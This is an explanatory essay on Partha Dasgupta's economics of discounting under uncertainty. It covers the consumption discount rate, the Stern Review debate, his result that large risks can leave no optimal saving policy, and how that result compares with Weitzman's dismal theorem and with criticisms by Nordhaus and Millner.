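# Partha Dasgupta on catastrophe, uncertainty and fat-tailed risk in social cost-benefit analysis

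## How Dasgupta discounts an uncertain future

Partha Dasgupta is an emeritus professor of economics at the University of Cambridge and a co-founder of its Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. He wrote *The Economics of Biodiversity* (the Dasgupta Review), which he submitted to the UK Treasury in February 2021. Since the early 1970s he has written about social cost-benefit analysis, a method for judging public policies. Economists who use it forecast how a policy would affect people now and later, put a value on each gain and loss, and add them up.

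Cutting carbon emissions costs money now and protects people who will live a century or two from now, in conditions that nobody can forecast well. Dasgupta developed his ideas on discounting partly in an argument over the Stern Review, a 2006 report on the economics of climate change that Nicholas Stern led for the UK government. In *Accounting for well-being* (2006), a comment written that November, he concluded that the Review's call to spend about 1% of world GDP a year came more from its authors' views on fairness between generations than from new climate science. He gave the full argument two years later in *Discounting climate change* (2008).

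### Felicity and the consumption discount rate

The framework goes back to a 1928 paper on saving by the Cambridge philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey. Each generation has a level of well-being at each date, which Dasgupta calls its felicity, and he takes felicity to depend only on the generation's average consumption, C:

U(C) = C^(1−η) / (1−η)

The formula is undefined when η = 1, so the logarithm of C replaces it. The parameter η (eta), the elasticity of marginal felicity, measures how quickly an extra unit of consumption loses value as people get richer. Marginal felicity is C^(−η), so doubling consumption halves the value of an extra unit if η = 1 and cuts it to an eighth if η = 3. When η is above 1, U(C) rises towards zero as consumption grows and falls without limit as consumption approaches zero. The lack of a lower bound does no harm in ordinary calculations, but it matters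 a great deal when consumption might collapse.

Intergenerational well-being is the sum of felicities over all dates, with each year's felicity marked down at the time discount rate δ (delta):

W = U(C₀) + U(C₁)/(1+δ) + U(C₂)/(1+δ)² + …

When the future is uncertain, society maximises the expected value of this sum.

Now suppose society gives up one unit of consumption this year. How much extra must people get next year for W to stay the same? Call the answer 1 + ρ; then ρ (rho) is the consumption discount rate. The sacrifice costs C₀^(−η) in felicity. The compensation adds (1 + ρ) × C₁^(−η) / (1 + δ). If consumption grows at rate g, so that C₁ = (1 + g)C₀, setting the two equal gives

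1 + ρ = (1 + δ)(1 + g)^η

and, for small δ and g, taking logarithms gives the approximation

ρ ≈ δ + ηg

There are two reasons to count a future unit of consumption for less than a present one. It comes later (δ), and it goes to richer people (ηg). The second reason depends on a forecast of consumption growth, so Dasgupta insists that nobody can choose a consumption discount rate arbitrarily. The rate can even be negative. If δ = 0, η = 2 and consumption will shrink by 1% a year, then ρ is −2%, and an extra unit is worth more later than now. When friends thought such examples unrealistic, he pointed out that several economies in sub-Saharan Africa shrank between 1970 and 2000.

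Dasgupta compared the economists William Cline, whose 1992 book urged aggressive cuts in emissions; William Nordhaus, who favoured gradual controls that tighten over the decades; and Stern. All three expected the world to keep getting richer. The last column below uses Stern's growth forecast of 1.3% a year.

| | δ (per year) | η | ρ (per year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cline | 0 | 1.5 | 1.95% |
| Nordhaus | 3% | 1 | 4.3% |
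| Stern | 0.1% | 1 | 1.4% |

(Dasgupta prints 2.05% for Cline, but 1.5 × 1.3% is 1.95%.) A loss of $1,000 a hundred years from now counts as about $250 today at a discount rate of 1.4% and about $15 at 4.3%, a 17-fold difference.

Figures that Nordhaus supplied from DICE, his model of climate and the economy, support the same conclusion. With his own choice of δ, the damage from emitting one more ton of carbon came to about $13. With Stern's δ in the same model, Dasgupta reported, it came to about $150, compared with $310 in the Stern Review. Most of the gap between the two camps therefore came from δ, but not all of it, since a somewhat more severe worst case raised the DICE figure to $400.

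### Why δ should be small and η larger than 1

Dasgupta agrees with Stern that δ, the rate of pure time preference, should be close to zero. A rate of 2% a year, which is common in economics, gives people living 35 years from now half the weight of people living today, merely because they live later. Dasgupta finds the philosophers' case against this hard to rebut. Stern sets δ at 0.1% a year to account for the chance that humanity goes extinct.

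Nordhaus chose δ and η together so that his model would match market interest rates and people's actual saving. Dasgupta calls this "an interesting, democratic move" but thinks it fails for climate change, because investors earn private returns and those who emit carbon do not pay for the damage. An energy-intensive investment may therefore be profitable for its owner but a loss for society. He also doubts that even thoughtful households maximise anything like W, which treats one person at two dates the same way as two different people. He criticises Cline and Stern too, for taking η from studies of consumer behaviour and δ from moral philosophers, which in his view is "neither good economics nor good philosophy".

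If δ is near zero, how consumption should be shared between poorer and richer generations depends almost entirely on η. Few people have an intuition for what an elasticity of 1 or 3 implies, so Dasgupta tries out values in thought experiments. In one, two people live on $360 and $36,000 a year. With η = 2, a 1% cut for the poor person is as bad as a 50% cut for the rich one. With η = 3, it is as bad as a 93% cut, which would leave the rich person with $2,520. Some readers will balk at that. But Dasgupta puts little weight on the exercise, because feelings about transfers between living people are mixed with worries about incentives.

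He trusts a test based on saving more. Imagine an economy without risk in which yearly output is a fixed fraction r of wealth, and wealth includes machines, skills, knowledge and natural capital. On the best path ρ must equal r. If ρ were lower than r, saving a little more would raise intergenerational well-being; if it were higher, saving a little less would. So r = δ + ηg, which means that consumption grows at g = (r − δ)/η. Wealth has to grow at the same rate. Saving is then g times wealth, output is r times wealth, and

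saving / output ≈ (r − δ) / (ηr)

With a return of 4% and Stern's δ of 0.1%, the best policy is to save 97% of output if η = 1, 49% if η = 2, 32% if η = 3 and 24% if η = 4. Britain at the time saved about 15%. Under η = 1, the present generation would live on less than 3% of what it produces to enrich descendants who will be far richer anyway. Dasgupta thought this "patently absurd" and concluded that η = 1 expresses hardly any concern about inequality. He suggests values of 2 to 3, possibly higher.

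For those who want evidence from behaviour, Dasgupta adds that in 1988 the economist Robert Hall estimated η at roughly 2 to 4 from American consumption data, and that in 1976 Stern himself inferred η = 2 from British income tax rates. Citing Hall is a little inconsistent with Dasgupta's complaint about Cline and Stern, though he does so only as a fallback.

Stern replied that the 97% figure is a product of a very artificial model. "Of course it is", Dasgupta answered. He argued that nobody can see which parameter produces which result in the large computer models Stern used, and that a stark model is better for finding out what an ethical assumption implies. He also holds that ethical values should give sensible advice in any world that might have existed, not only in the actual one.

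The economist Brad DeLong objected more specifically that the model leaves out technical progress that arrives without investment. If descendants will be richer whatever we do, there is less reason to save for them. Dasgupta replies that he has already counted knowledge as part of wealth, so any rise in productivity has to come from somebody's investment. That is consistent, but the 97% figure depends on this assumption, and a modeller who allows some free progress will get less extreme numbers. The sensitivity to η looks more robust. When Kathryn Smith examined the criticism with a global economic model, the saving rate fell to 26% once she used Stern's revised value of η.

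Thomas Schelling raised another objection, observing that rich countries give very little aid to poor people alive today. If their aid reflects how much they care about inequality, an η of 3 looks far too high, and it seems odd for them to make large sacrifices for future people instead. Dasgupta thinks the difference is responsibility, because the rich world is helping to cause the damage that future generations will suffer, whereas present poverty has many causes, including bad government that outsiders cannot easily fix. He does not claim that this argument is conclusive.

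### Saving as a precaution

Risk changes the analysis because η measures aversion to risk as well as to inequality. Dasgupta introduces risk by letting the return on wealth, r, vary from year to year, using a model that David Levhari and T. N. Srinivasan published in 1969. Each year's value of ln(1 + r) is drawn independently from the same normal distribution. Society knows the distribution's mean and variance but not what the returns will be.

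What should society now pay for one *sure* unit of consumption in the future? The unit will be most valuable if things go badly. And because marginal felicity climbs steeply as consumption falls, a bad outcome adds more to the unit's expected value than an equally likely good outcome takes away. When g, measured as growth in the logarithm of consumption, is normally distributed, the calculation has an exact answer. The risk-free discount rate is

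δ + ηE[g] − η²var(g)/2

where E[g] is expected growth and var(g) its variance. The last term is the precautionary motive. More risk means a lower discount rate, and so a stronger case for providing for the future.

Here η appears twice, with opposite signs. Suppose δ is 0.1% and expected growth is 1.3%. If the standard deviation of growth is 2%, the risk-free rate is about 1.4% with η = 1 and 3.8% with η = 3. Someone with the higher η would then do less for the future, because the likelihood that descendants will be richer outweighs the risk that they will be poor. If the standard deviation is 10%, the rates are 0.9% and −0.5%, and the person with the higher η would do more, out of fear that descendants will be poor. This reversal was behind one of Dasgupta's main criticisms of the Stern Review, which had not tested whether a higher η would justify spending more or less than 1% of GDP on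 climate change.

The same opposing effects appear in the saving rate. Risk adds approximately (η − 1)σ²/(2r) to the share of output that society should save, where σ² is the variance of ln(1 + r) and r is now the average return. With η = 1 the addition is zero, so society would save the same amount however risky the future became, which Dasgupta regards as another argument against that value. With an average return of 4% and a standard deviation about as large, the best saving rate rises from 49% to about 51% if η = 2, and from 32% to about 36% if η = 3. (Dasgupta prints 52% and 38%, slightly more than his formula gives.) If the standard deviation is twice the mean, the best rate for η = 3 is about 46%.

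Moderate risk therefore makes a noticeable difference, but one far too small to overturn the saving test. In this model, η = 3 implies more saving than η = 1 only if the standard deviation of the yearly return exceeds about 16%, and when it is slightly higher than that, the model has no best policy.

### Should the discount rate fall over time?

The risk-free rate in this model is the same at every horizon. Martin Weitzman, a Harvard economist, argued that uncertainty should make the rate decline as the horizon lengthens. For a 2001 study, he asked about 2,800 economists for their single best estimate of the rate to use for long-lived environmental projects. He used the spread of the 2,160 replies to derive a rate that starts positive and falls towards zero. Dasgupta did not give an estimate. He could not see why one rate should hold for 300 years, since that would require consumption to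 grow at a constant pace throughout.

Weitzman returned to the question in *A Review of The Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change* (2007), where he stressed that economists are much less sure than supposed about which interest rate to use. His argument for a declining rate now assumed that growth will be constant at an unknown level. Each possible level implies its own discount rate through δ + ηg. He argued that society should value a future benefit by averaging the present values that these rates produce, not the rates themselves.

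Suppose the discount rate is equally likely to be 1% or 5%. A benefit of $1,000 a hundred years from now is worth $368 in the first case and $7 in the second, for an average of about $187. A single rate of about 1.7% would give the same value, which is below the 3% midpoint. The equivalent rate is 2.8% for a benefit ten years away and 1.2% for one 300 years away. It approaches the lowest possible rate at long horizons because the 5% case contributes almost nothing to the average.

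Dasgupta objects to the premise, not the arithmetic. He knows of no reason to consider only futures in which growth never changes. Output is uncertain because production is subject to good and bad luck, and he thinks economists should model that luck directly. When he does so, with a new random draw each year, the decline disappears.

Weitzman's and Dasgupta's results differ because they make different assumptions about how long good or bad luck lasts. If yearly shocks are independent, good and bad years partly cancel out, so the variance of total growth rises in proportion to the number of years and the precautionary correction *per year* stays constant. If a single draw fixes growth for ever, nothing cancels, the variance rises with the square of the number of years, and the correction per year grows with the horizon. A fresh draw every year seems about as special an assumption as one draw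 for all time, and if slumps tend to persist, the discount rate falls somewhat even when growth is not constant. Dasgupta's objection refutes the claim that uncertainty as such implies a falling rate, but not the weaker claim that persistent uncertainty does. He also accepts a falling rate on other grounds: with δ = 0 and η = 2, ρ falls from 4% to zero if growth is forecast to slow from 2% a year to zero.

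### Thin and fat tails

The variance is a good guide to risk when extreme outcomes are rare enough to ignore. This depends on the tails of the distribution, where probability falls as outcomes become more extreme. It falls exponentially or faster in a thin-tailed distribution, such as the normal, and more slowly in a fat-tailed one, for example as a power of the size of the outcome, as in the Pareto distribution. Usage varies for borderline cases. Conte and Kelly (2021), in *Understanding the Improbable*, reserve "fat" for distributions that decline like a power and call the log-normal "heavy-tailed".

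Two distributions can give similar probabilities for ordinary outcomes but very different ones for extreme outcomes. In *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2011) fitted a normal and a Pareto distribution to climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide in the air. He set both to give a 50% chance of more than 3°C and a 15% chance of more than 4.5°C. The probability of warming above 10°C is about 7 in 10 million under the normal distribution and 1.4% under the Pareto, some 20,000 times as high. Weitzman admitted that any such curve-fitting is close to speculation, since there is little experience to guide the choice between the two.

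Dasgupta describes the risk in his model as thin-tailed, because the logarithm of the return follows a normal distribution. The model still has problems when the variance is large, despite the thin tails.

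## When large risks leave no best policy

In Dasgupta's model of risky returns, society consumes part of its wealth, K, each year, and the rest earns the return r:

K(t+1) = (K(t) − C(t)) × (1 + r)

Since ln(1 + r) is normal, with mean μ and variance σ², the expected return r̄ satisfies 1 + r̄ = exp(μ + σ²/2). Levhari and Srinivasan showed that the best policy, if there is one, saves the same share of wealth every year:

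s** = (1+r̄)^(−(η−1)/η) × (1+δ)^(−1/η) × exp((η−1)σ²/2)

(This is a share of wealth, not of output. With a return of 4%, a society that saves about 96% of its wealth just keeps that wealth constant.)

When η is above 1, the first two factors are at most 1, but the third rises without limit as σ grows. At some point the formula gives a saving rate of 100% or more. Taking logarithms, Dasgupta finds that this happens when

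σ²/2 ≥ ln(1+δ)/(η(η−1)) + ln(1+r̄)/η

His Proposition 4 is that no optimum policy exists if σ satisfies this inequality.

### Why every policy fails

An impossible saving rate might only mean that the formula has stopped applying. To see that the trouble goes deeper, suppose society saves a fixed share s of its wealth each year and consumes the rest. Consumption after t years is then its initial level times s^t times the product of t random returns. Felicity is −C^(−(η−1))/(η−1), and because the returns are independent, each extra year multiplies its expected value by the same amount. After discounting, the multiplier is

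q = A / s^(η−1), where A = (1+r̄)^(−(η−1)) × exp(η(η−1)σ²/2) / (1+δ)

Felicity is negative here, so a multiplier above 1 means expected losses grow from year to year. Average growth and discounting lower A, and risk raises it. Expected felicity is finite at every date, however large σ is, because the tail of a normal distribution falls faster than felicity worsens. But society adds up expected felicity over infinitely many dates, and this geometric series converges only if q is below 1.

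If A is below 1, society can keep q below 1 by saving enough, and the best saving rate is s** = A^(1/η). If A is 1 or more, no saving rate gives a finite sum. Any s below 1 makes q larger than A, so the sum is minus infinity. If s is 1, society consumes nothing, and felicity is minus infinity at every date.

Varying the saving rate from year to year, or in response to luck, would not help either. Suppose society cares only about this year and the next T years. Working backwards from the last year, one finds that the best policy consumes this share of wealth now:

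1 / (1 + s** + s**² + … + s**^T)

The well-being it achieves is proportional to minus the denominator raised to the power η. As T increases, the denominator approaches 1/(1 − s**) if s** is below 1 and grows without limit otherwise. Since felicity is never positive, extra years can only lower the total, so no policy for an endless future can beat the best policy for its first T years, whatever T is. When s** is at least 1, every policy therefore yields a well-being of minus infinity.

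Dasgupta explains the result in two ways. He writes that a higher saving rate is always better, up to the point where nobody consumes anything. He also writes that "every saving policy yields an infinitely awful outcome". Over an endless horizon only the second explanation is correct, because every policy has a value of minus infinity and so none is better than another. The first is a fair description of a long but finite horizon, since the best share to consume now shrinks towards zero as the horizon T grows.

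Dasgupta concludes that consumption discount rates cannot be defined and that cost-benefit analysis becomes meaningless. The claim about discount rates is slightly too strong, because one can still calculate what a sure unit of consumption at a particular date is worth, given a saving rate. But policies cannot be ranked, because total well-being is minus infinity with or without a project.

### How much risk it takes

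With an expected return of 4% and δ at 0.1%, the inequality gives these thresholds:

| η | Threshold σ | μ at the threshold | σ/μ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 23.4% | 1.2% | 20 |
| 2 | 20.1% | 1.9% | 10.5 |
| 3 | 16.3% | 2.6% | 6.3 |
| 4 | 14.1% | 2.9% | 4.8 |

For η = 2, Dasgupta reports a threshold of about 0.20 and a ratio "a little over 10", which agrees with the table. For η = 3, he reports about 0.17 and "a bit over 7", but his formula gives 0.163 and 6.3, and even his own rounded figures for σ and μ give a ratio of 6.3. The slip doesn't weaken his argument, which holds at a slightly lower level of risk than he thought.

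The threshold falls as η rises, so the problem arises at a lower σ for the high values of η that Dasgupta recommends on ethical grounds. An η close enough to 1 would avoid the problem for any given σ, but he dismisses that as a "technical fix", given the ethical case against such values. A higher time discount rate raises the threshold only slightly. With η = 3, Nordhaus's δ of 3% raises it from 16.3% to 19%.

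Dasgupta calls this amount of risk large, "but perhaps not remarkably so". At the threshold for η = 3, society would lose at least about 13% of its wealth in roughly one year out of six. Swings of that size are familiar in share prices but would be extraordinary for the world's total wealth. But Dasgupta uses a large σ to represent ignorance about a much warmer world, and past fluctuations are a poor guide to what such a world would be like.

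The best saving rate in the model also becomes extreme as risk rises, before the point where no best rate exists. With η = 3, it is 32% of output without risk, 58% when σ is 10%, 90% when σ is 15% and 98% when σ is 16%. The last figure is slightly above the 97% that Dasgupta found absurd under η = 1.

Very improbable futures produce this result. If η = 3, σ = 17% (just above the threshold) and society saves 99% of its wealth each year, median consumption grows by about 1.5% a year. The chance that people are richer than today is then 81% after a century and 99.7% after a thousand years. Yet the discounted expected loss of felicity is 15 times its initial size after a century and about 760 billion times after a thousand years.

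At 100 years, half of the expected loss comes from futures with a combined probability of about 1 in 3,000, in which consumption has fallen to 1.3% of today's level or less. At 1,000 years, half comes from futures with a combined probability below 1 in 10^26, in which consumption is less than a billionth of a billionth of today's. No economy could function at that level, and we could not test whether the normal distribution is right so far from its centre. The proof is sound, but it produces infinity only if we take the felicity formula and the distribution literally where neither has any support.

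Every policy can be infinitely bad even if the distribution of returns in a single year has no long tail. Suppose that each year brings a 22% gain or a 14% loss with equal probability, so that the average return is again 4%. With η = 3, every policy is still infinitely bad, because losses can compound over arbitrarily long runs of bad years.

### Weitzman's dismal theorem

Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, obtained an infinity without compounding. His model has only two periods, the present and a future about two centuries away. Present consumption equals 1, and Y is the logarithm of future consumption, so it measures growth between the periods. The amount of present consumption that society should give up for one sure unit in the future is

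β × E[exp(−ηY)]

where β is the discount factor for time and exp(−ηY) is marginal felicity. If Y is normal with a known mean and standard deviation, this value is finite, and it leads to the same formula for the risk-free rate that Dasgupta uses.

Weitzman then asks what happens if nobody knows the standard deviation. His motivating example is climate sensitivity, the warming caused by doubling carbon dioxide. From 22 studies that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change had cited in 2007, he estimated about a 5% chance that this warming exceeds 7°C and about a 1% chance that it exceeds 10°C. After roughly allowing for the further greenhouse gases that a hotter planet would release, he used a 5% chance of more than 10°C and a 1% chance of more than 20°C. He called these figures extremely crude, as any estimates for unobserved events must be.

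The derivation starts from what people believe before they see any data. Call the unknown standard deviation τ. Weitzman gives each possible value a prior weight proportional to τ^(−k), so a larger k means more initial confidence that τ is small. People then observe n independent values of Y, which he likens to the findings of n studies, and update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. To predict the next value, they average the normal distributions for all possible values of τ, using the updated weights. The predicted density is proportional to

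(1 + (y − μ)²/(nν))^(−(n+k)/2)

where μ is now the known mean of Y and ν is the sample variance. This is a Student-t distribution. Near the centre it looks much like a normal distribution, but its tails fall only as the power n + k of the distance from the mean.

The last step is to multiply this density by exp(−ηy) and integrate over all values of y. As y goes to minus infinity, consumption approaches zero and exp(−ηy) grows exponentially. A normal density would fall fast enough to keep the integral finite, but this density falls only as a power of |y|, so the integral diverges and the value of a sure unit is infinite. More data raises the power, but the integral still diverges because an exponential outgrows any power.

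The divergence sets in where the product of density and marginal felicity starts to rise again as y falls, which for modest sample variances is roughly (n + k)/η below the mean of y. If η = 2 and n + k is 10, consumption there is around 1% of its central level, a catastrophe one can at least imagine. If n + k is 100, it is about 2 × 10^(−22) of that level. With plenty of data, then, the infinity comes from outcomes as meaningless as those in Dasgupta's model at long horizons.

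Weitzman's argument works for almost any distribution of the shock, not only the normal, provided that bad outcomes are possible. The distribution can even have a finite range, because an unknown scale can stretch that range without limit. The result depends on the prior, however, because one that falls faster than any power of τ can give a finite answer. He argues that this answer will then depend heavily on the prior.

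### A floor based on the value of a life

Weitzman gets a finite number by putting a floor D under consumption and treating anything lower as death. He links D to the value of a statistical life, which economists estimate from what people will pay to reduce small risks of dying. He expresses this value as λ, the extra consumption a person requires per unit of added risk, as a multiple of current consumption. Someone who would accept a 1-in-10,000 chance of death for 1% more consumption has a λ of 100.

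If the felicity of death is set at zero, felicity at or above the floor is

U(C; D) = (C^(1−η) − D^(1−η)) / (1−η)

At current consumption of 1, a person who is indifferent to a small extra risk must have λ = U(1; D), since marginal felicity is also 1. Solving for D gives

D = (1 + (η−1)λ)^(−1/(η−1))

Weitzman assumes here that η is above 1, so a higher value of life implies a lower floor. If η is 2 and λ is 100, which is roughly in line with estimates for individuals, the floor is about 1% of current consumption. If λ is 1,000, the floor is about 0.1%. He thinks the corresponding value for civilisation, or for life on Earth, is presumably much higher than 100, but he does not claim to know it.

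Capping marginal felicity at its value at the floor makes the value of a sure unit of future consumption finite for any given λ. The dismal theorem is that, for any n and k, this value grows without limit as λ does. The cap shows how sensitive the value can be to λ. With η = 2, an extra unit can count for at most about 10,000 times its present value if λ is 100, and about a million times if λ is 1,000.

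If λ is fixed, the calculated value approaches the true one as data accumulate. But for any fixed amount of data, a large enough λ can make the calculated value arbitrarily large. Weitzman therefore did not think that getting rid of the infinity solves the problem, because the finite result still depends on λ, which nobody can estimate well. He added that a credible simulation would have to include losses of up to 99% of consumption, which no climate model then in use did. He also limited the argument to risks that threaten nearly everything people value, since the losses from a risk to one small part of an economy are naturally limited.

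### How the two results differ

Weitzman, Dasgupta and Nordhaus label the tails of distributions differently, which can make their results look more alike, or more opposed, than they are. Weitzman calls the log-normal distribution fat-tailed, whereas Dasgupta applies "thin-tailed" to the logarithm of the return. Nordhaus reserves "thin-tailed" for distributions with a finite range and calls the normal distribution medium-tailed. The clearest comparison is between the distributions of log consumption.

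| | Dasgupta | Weitzman |
|---|---|---|
| Log consumption | Normal, with known mean and variance | Student-t, because the variance is unknown |
| Time | Endless, with shocks that compound | One future date |
| What becomes infinite | Expected losses of felicity, summed over all dates | The value of one sure unit of consumption |
| Risk required | σ at or above a threshold | Any unknown scale, with finite data |
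| η required | Above 1 | Above 0 |

The last row reflects a difference between felicity and marginal felicity. Dasgupta's sum can reach minus infinity only if felicity has no lower bound, because discounting would keep the sum finite if felicity were bounded. Weitzman's integral contains marginal felicity, C^(−η), which rises without limit as consumption approaches zero for any positive η. When η = 1, for example, expected felicity is finite under his Student-t distribution as long as n + k is above 2, but the value of a sure unit of consumption is infinite.

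In Dasgupta's model, the value today of a sure unit of consumption at any given date is finite, though it can be absurdly high. In the earlier example, with η = 3, σ = 17% and 99% of wealth saved, the risk-free discount rate is about −8.5% a year. At that rate, a sure unit a century from now would be worth about 4,900 units today.

Combining the two ideas makes the problem worse. Suppose that σ is constant but unknown in Dasgupta's model, with a one-in-a-million chance of lying above the threshold. Expected well-being is then an average of a finite number and minus infinity, which is minus infinity. The same result follows whenever society cannot rule out that σ is above the threshold, even without a fat-tailed distribution.

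### Dasgupta's response to fat tails

Dasgupta begins his discussion of large risks by saying that nobody should believe a model that puts explicit probabilities on events 100 to 200 years away. He notes that both the expected return and σ in the model are unknown, and that people will only ever have a finite record for estimating them. He cites two 2007 papers by Weitzman, along with work by Hashem Pesaran and colleagues, for the finding that beliefs about these quantities can plausibly have a thick lower tail. A very long run of poor returns would then not be improbable. He thinks this is relevant to climate change because there is almost no usable record from a world 3°C warmer than today's.

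Dasgupta then sets the fat tails aside. Working "with one hand tied behind our back", as he puts it, he assumes that the expected return and σ are known, and takes the statistical evidence to mean only that σ is large. Someone who rejects Weitzman's fat tails therefore still has to deal with Proposition 4. But the proposition is not a more general form of the dismal theorem, because it adds an endless future and shocks that compound. He does not discuss the theorem by name.

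Dasgupta returned to fat tails in *The Economics of Biodiversity: The Dasgupta Review*, where the chapter on risk and uncertainty has an annex titled "Fat Tails and Unbounded Utilities: St. Petersburg Paradoxes". Nicolaus Bernoulli introduced the St. Petersburg paradox in 1713. In the standard version, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *The St. Petersburg Paradox*, someone flips a fair coin until it lands heads and wins $2^n if that takes n flips. The chance of needing n flips is 1/2^n, so each possible value of n adds $1 to the expected prize. The expected prize is therefore infinite, although every actual prize is finite and hardly anyone would pay much to play.

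Cato (2020), in *From the St. Petersburg paradox to the dismal theorem*, uses a simple discrete distribution to show how the paradox resembles Weitzman's result. One can also run Bernoulli's game in reverse, so that consumption falls to 1/2^n of today's level with probability 1/2^n. With η = 2, felicity is −1/C, or −2^n, so each value of n contributes −1 to expected felicity and the total is minus infinity. With η = 1, the total is finite.

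Proposition 4 has the same structure, with years in place of coin flips. In the example with σ = 17%, consumption eventually grows in almost every possible future. Total well-being in each of those futures is finite, but its average over all futures is negative infinity.

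## Bounded losses, irreversible change and the case for precaution

Hardly anyone believes that every climate policy is infinitely bad, so at least one of the assumptions behind Proposition 4 has to change. Dasgupta considers four changes that would make total well-being finite again, but finds none of them entirely satisfactory.

### Dasgupta's escape routes

One way to avoid the problem is to exclude the worst returns. The computer models used in climate economics do this implicitly, because they consider only a finite number of scenarios. In Dasgupta's own model, it would mean truncating the normal distribution of ln(1 + r) on the left, but he objects that there is no ready rule for where to truncate it.

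Because ordinary losses compound, ruling out only freakishly bad years does not ensure that a best policy exists. With η = 3, δ = 0.1%, σ = 17% and an average return of 4% before any losses are ruled out, a best policy exists only if a yearly loss of more than about 34% is impossible. This removes roughly one year in 200. If the largest possible loss is just below that limit, society should save nearly all its output. If it is 25%, the best saving rate drops to about 81%. With σ at 25%, losses above about 30% must be ruled out, but they occur one year in 14, which is too often to dismiss them as remote possibilities.

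Society could instead put a lower bound on felicity, so that even total collapse counts as a finite loss. This requires an elasticity below 1 at very low consumption, whereas Dasgupta wants one of 2 to 3 at ordinary levels. He says economists have very little experience with such felicity functions.

Elsewhere in the paper, Dasgupta proposes experiments with an η that rises with consumption. He thinks that when δ is near zero, a single η has to account for too much. He sees no merit in a constant η except that it makes the mathematics easy, and he suspects that many of the ethical puzzles in this field come from assuming it.

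Ending the horizon at a fixed date also works, but he objects that any date would be arbitrary. The date would largely determine the policy. In the example with σ = 17%, society should now save 77% of its output if the world ends in 100 years, 90% if it ends in 200 and 99.4% if it ends in 1,000.

The remaining possibility is to keep the endless future but make survival less and less likely. If δ represents the risk of extinction, humanity's chance of surviving each year is 1/(1 + δ). With η = 3 and a 4% return, a best policy exists if δ is above 0.8% when σ is 17%, and above 11.5% when σ is 25%. At 11.5%, humanity would have a better than even chance of going extinct within seven years. Since no constant δ is high enough for every σ, Dasgupta considers a hazard rate that rises without limit, but he says we have little intuition for how to specify one in a scientifically reasonable way.

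Bounding felicity seems the most defensible of these changes. It revises a value judgement about near-zero consumption that nobody had good grounds for, while the others change the forecast to make the mathematics work.

### Objections to the dismal theorem

Economists had a similar argument about Weitzman's dismal theorem, in which the value of a sure unit of future consumption grows without limit. In *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, Millner (2013) divided the criticisms into those of the theorem's relevance to cost-benefit analysis, those of its fat tails, and those of its assumption about felicity when consumption is near zero, and found only the last group convincing.

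Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, pointed out that the theorem does not include policy. It concerns the first unit that society sends to the future with certainty, and an infinite value for that unit shows only that society should send something. Once society has guaranteed the future a finite amount, future consumption cannot fall below it, so another unit has a finite value and the best transfer is less than everything society owns. Nordhaus added that even a dominant tail is irrelevant to a decision if no available policy can prevent the worst outcomes.

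Millner replies that nobody can send consumption into a warmer world with certainty, because catastrophe remains conceivable under a wide range of policies. He therefore assumes that cutting emissions only changes the odds. Suppose that, for large T, the probability density of warming by T degrees falls as T^(−g) and consumption falls as T^(−γ). The lost felicity grows as T^(γ(η−1)), so expected felicity is finite only if

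g > 1 + γ(η − 1)

Nordhaus's DICE model has γ = 2, and the climate scientists Gerard Roe and Marcia Baker derived g = 2 for climate sensitivity. With these values, η must be below 1.5. With Weitzman's steeper damage estimate, γ ≈ 6.7, η must be below 1.15. Dasgupta's preferred values of η are too high in both cases. If no amount of abatement thins the tail enough, every policy has a value of minus infinity, much as in Proposition 4.

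Dasgupta's result includes a policy, the saving rate, so Nordhaus's complaint does not apply to it. The argument about sure transfers still applies, because all wealth in the model earns the same risky return. If society could also store goods without loss, it could use up the store slowly enough to keep the discounted sum finite for any σ. With η = 3 and δ = 0.1%, that means consuming less than 0.05% of the store each year. But a store that survives every possible disaster forever is even less plausible than a sure transfer to a single future date.

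The criticism of fat tails is partly statistical. Millner notes that another standard way of representing ignorance, the principle of maximum entropy, leads to thin tails. Nordhaus argues that scientists' beliefs about climate sensitivity come mostly from physical principles, not from a sample of past values. Using 400,000 years of Antarctic ice-core data, he concluded that one could cut off the distribution of climate sensitivity at around 12°C. A more sensitive climate also takes longer to reach its final temperature, which is a physical reason to expect limited warming at any given date.

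Millner accepts that warming may be bounded but denies that this bounds the economic loss. The usual damage formulas leave people with some consumption even at average temperatures high enough to boil human blood. If consumption falls to zero at some finite temperature, any chance of reaching that temperature makes the expected loss infinite again.

Nordhaus also looked for fat tails in economic history. In data on 188 countries from 1950 to 2007, he found that output per person fell by at least 15% in about 11% of ten-year periods, and by more than half in 1.1%. He fitted power laws to these declines and got exponents from about 2.3 to 4.5. Using an exponent of 3 as an example, he concluded that the value of a sure unit would be infinite only if η were at least 4.

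That threshold is one too high because Nordhaus estimated the exponent of the cumulative probability but applied a condition meant for the exponent of the density, which is smaller by one. The correct threshold is 3. For declines of over 70%, Nordhaus found an exponent of about 2.4, which lowers the threshold to about 2.4 and puts it inside Dasgupta's range. The evidence is thin either way, because the most extreme observations all come from Liberia, which could still trade with the rest of the world and receive aid from it.

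None of this affects Dasgupta's result, because he assumes thin tails and a known variance. Only a tight limit on yearly losses helps his model.

Both results, however, depend on felicity near zero. Nordhaus imagines a killer asteroid that humanity could deflect for $10 trillion. If η is above 1 and an impact would leave no consumption at all, society should pay even if the chance of impact is 10^(−1,000,000). To avoid such conclusions, Millner borrows a function from finance. For h above 1, one can write it as

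U(C) = −(ν + C/h)^(1−h)

The function's elasticity, hC/(hν + C), is zero at zero consumption and rises towards h as consumption grows, which is the pattern Dasgupta asked for. Felicity and marginal felicity are finite at zero consumption. With h = 4 and a very fat-tailed distribution, Millner calculates that the value of a sure unit changes by a factor of about 100 million as ν goes from 0.001 to 1. The value hardly changes when ν is above 1, so he suggests using ν in that range as a good alternative.

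This stability has a drawback. If today's consumption is 1 and ν = 1, the elasticity today is only 0.8, even lower than the η = 1 that Dasgupta rejected, and an extra unit for people who have nothing counts for at most 2.4 times as much as a unit today. To get an elasticity of 2 today, ν has to be 0.25, which raises the maximum to 16 times. With ν = 0.01, the maximum is about 460,000 times.

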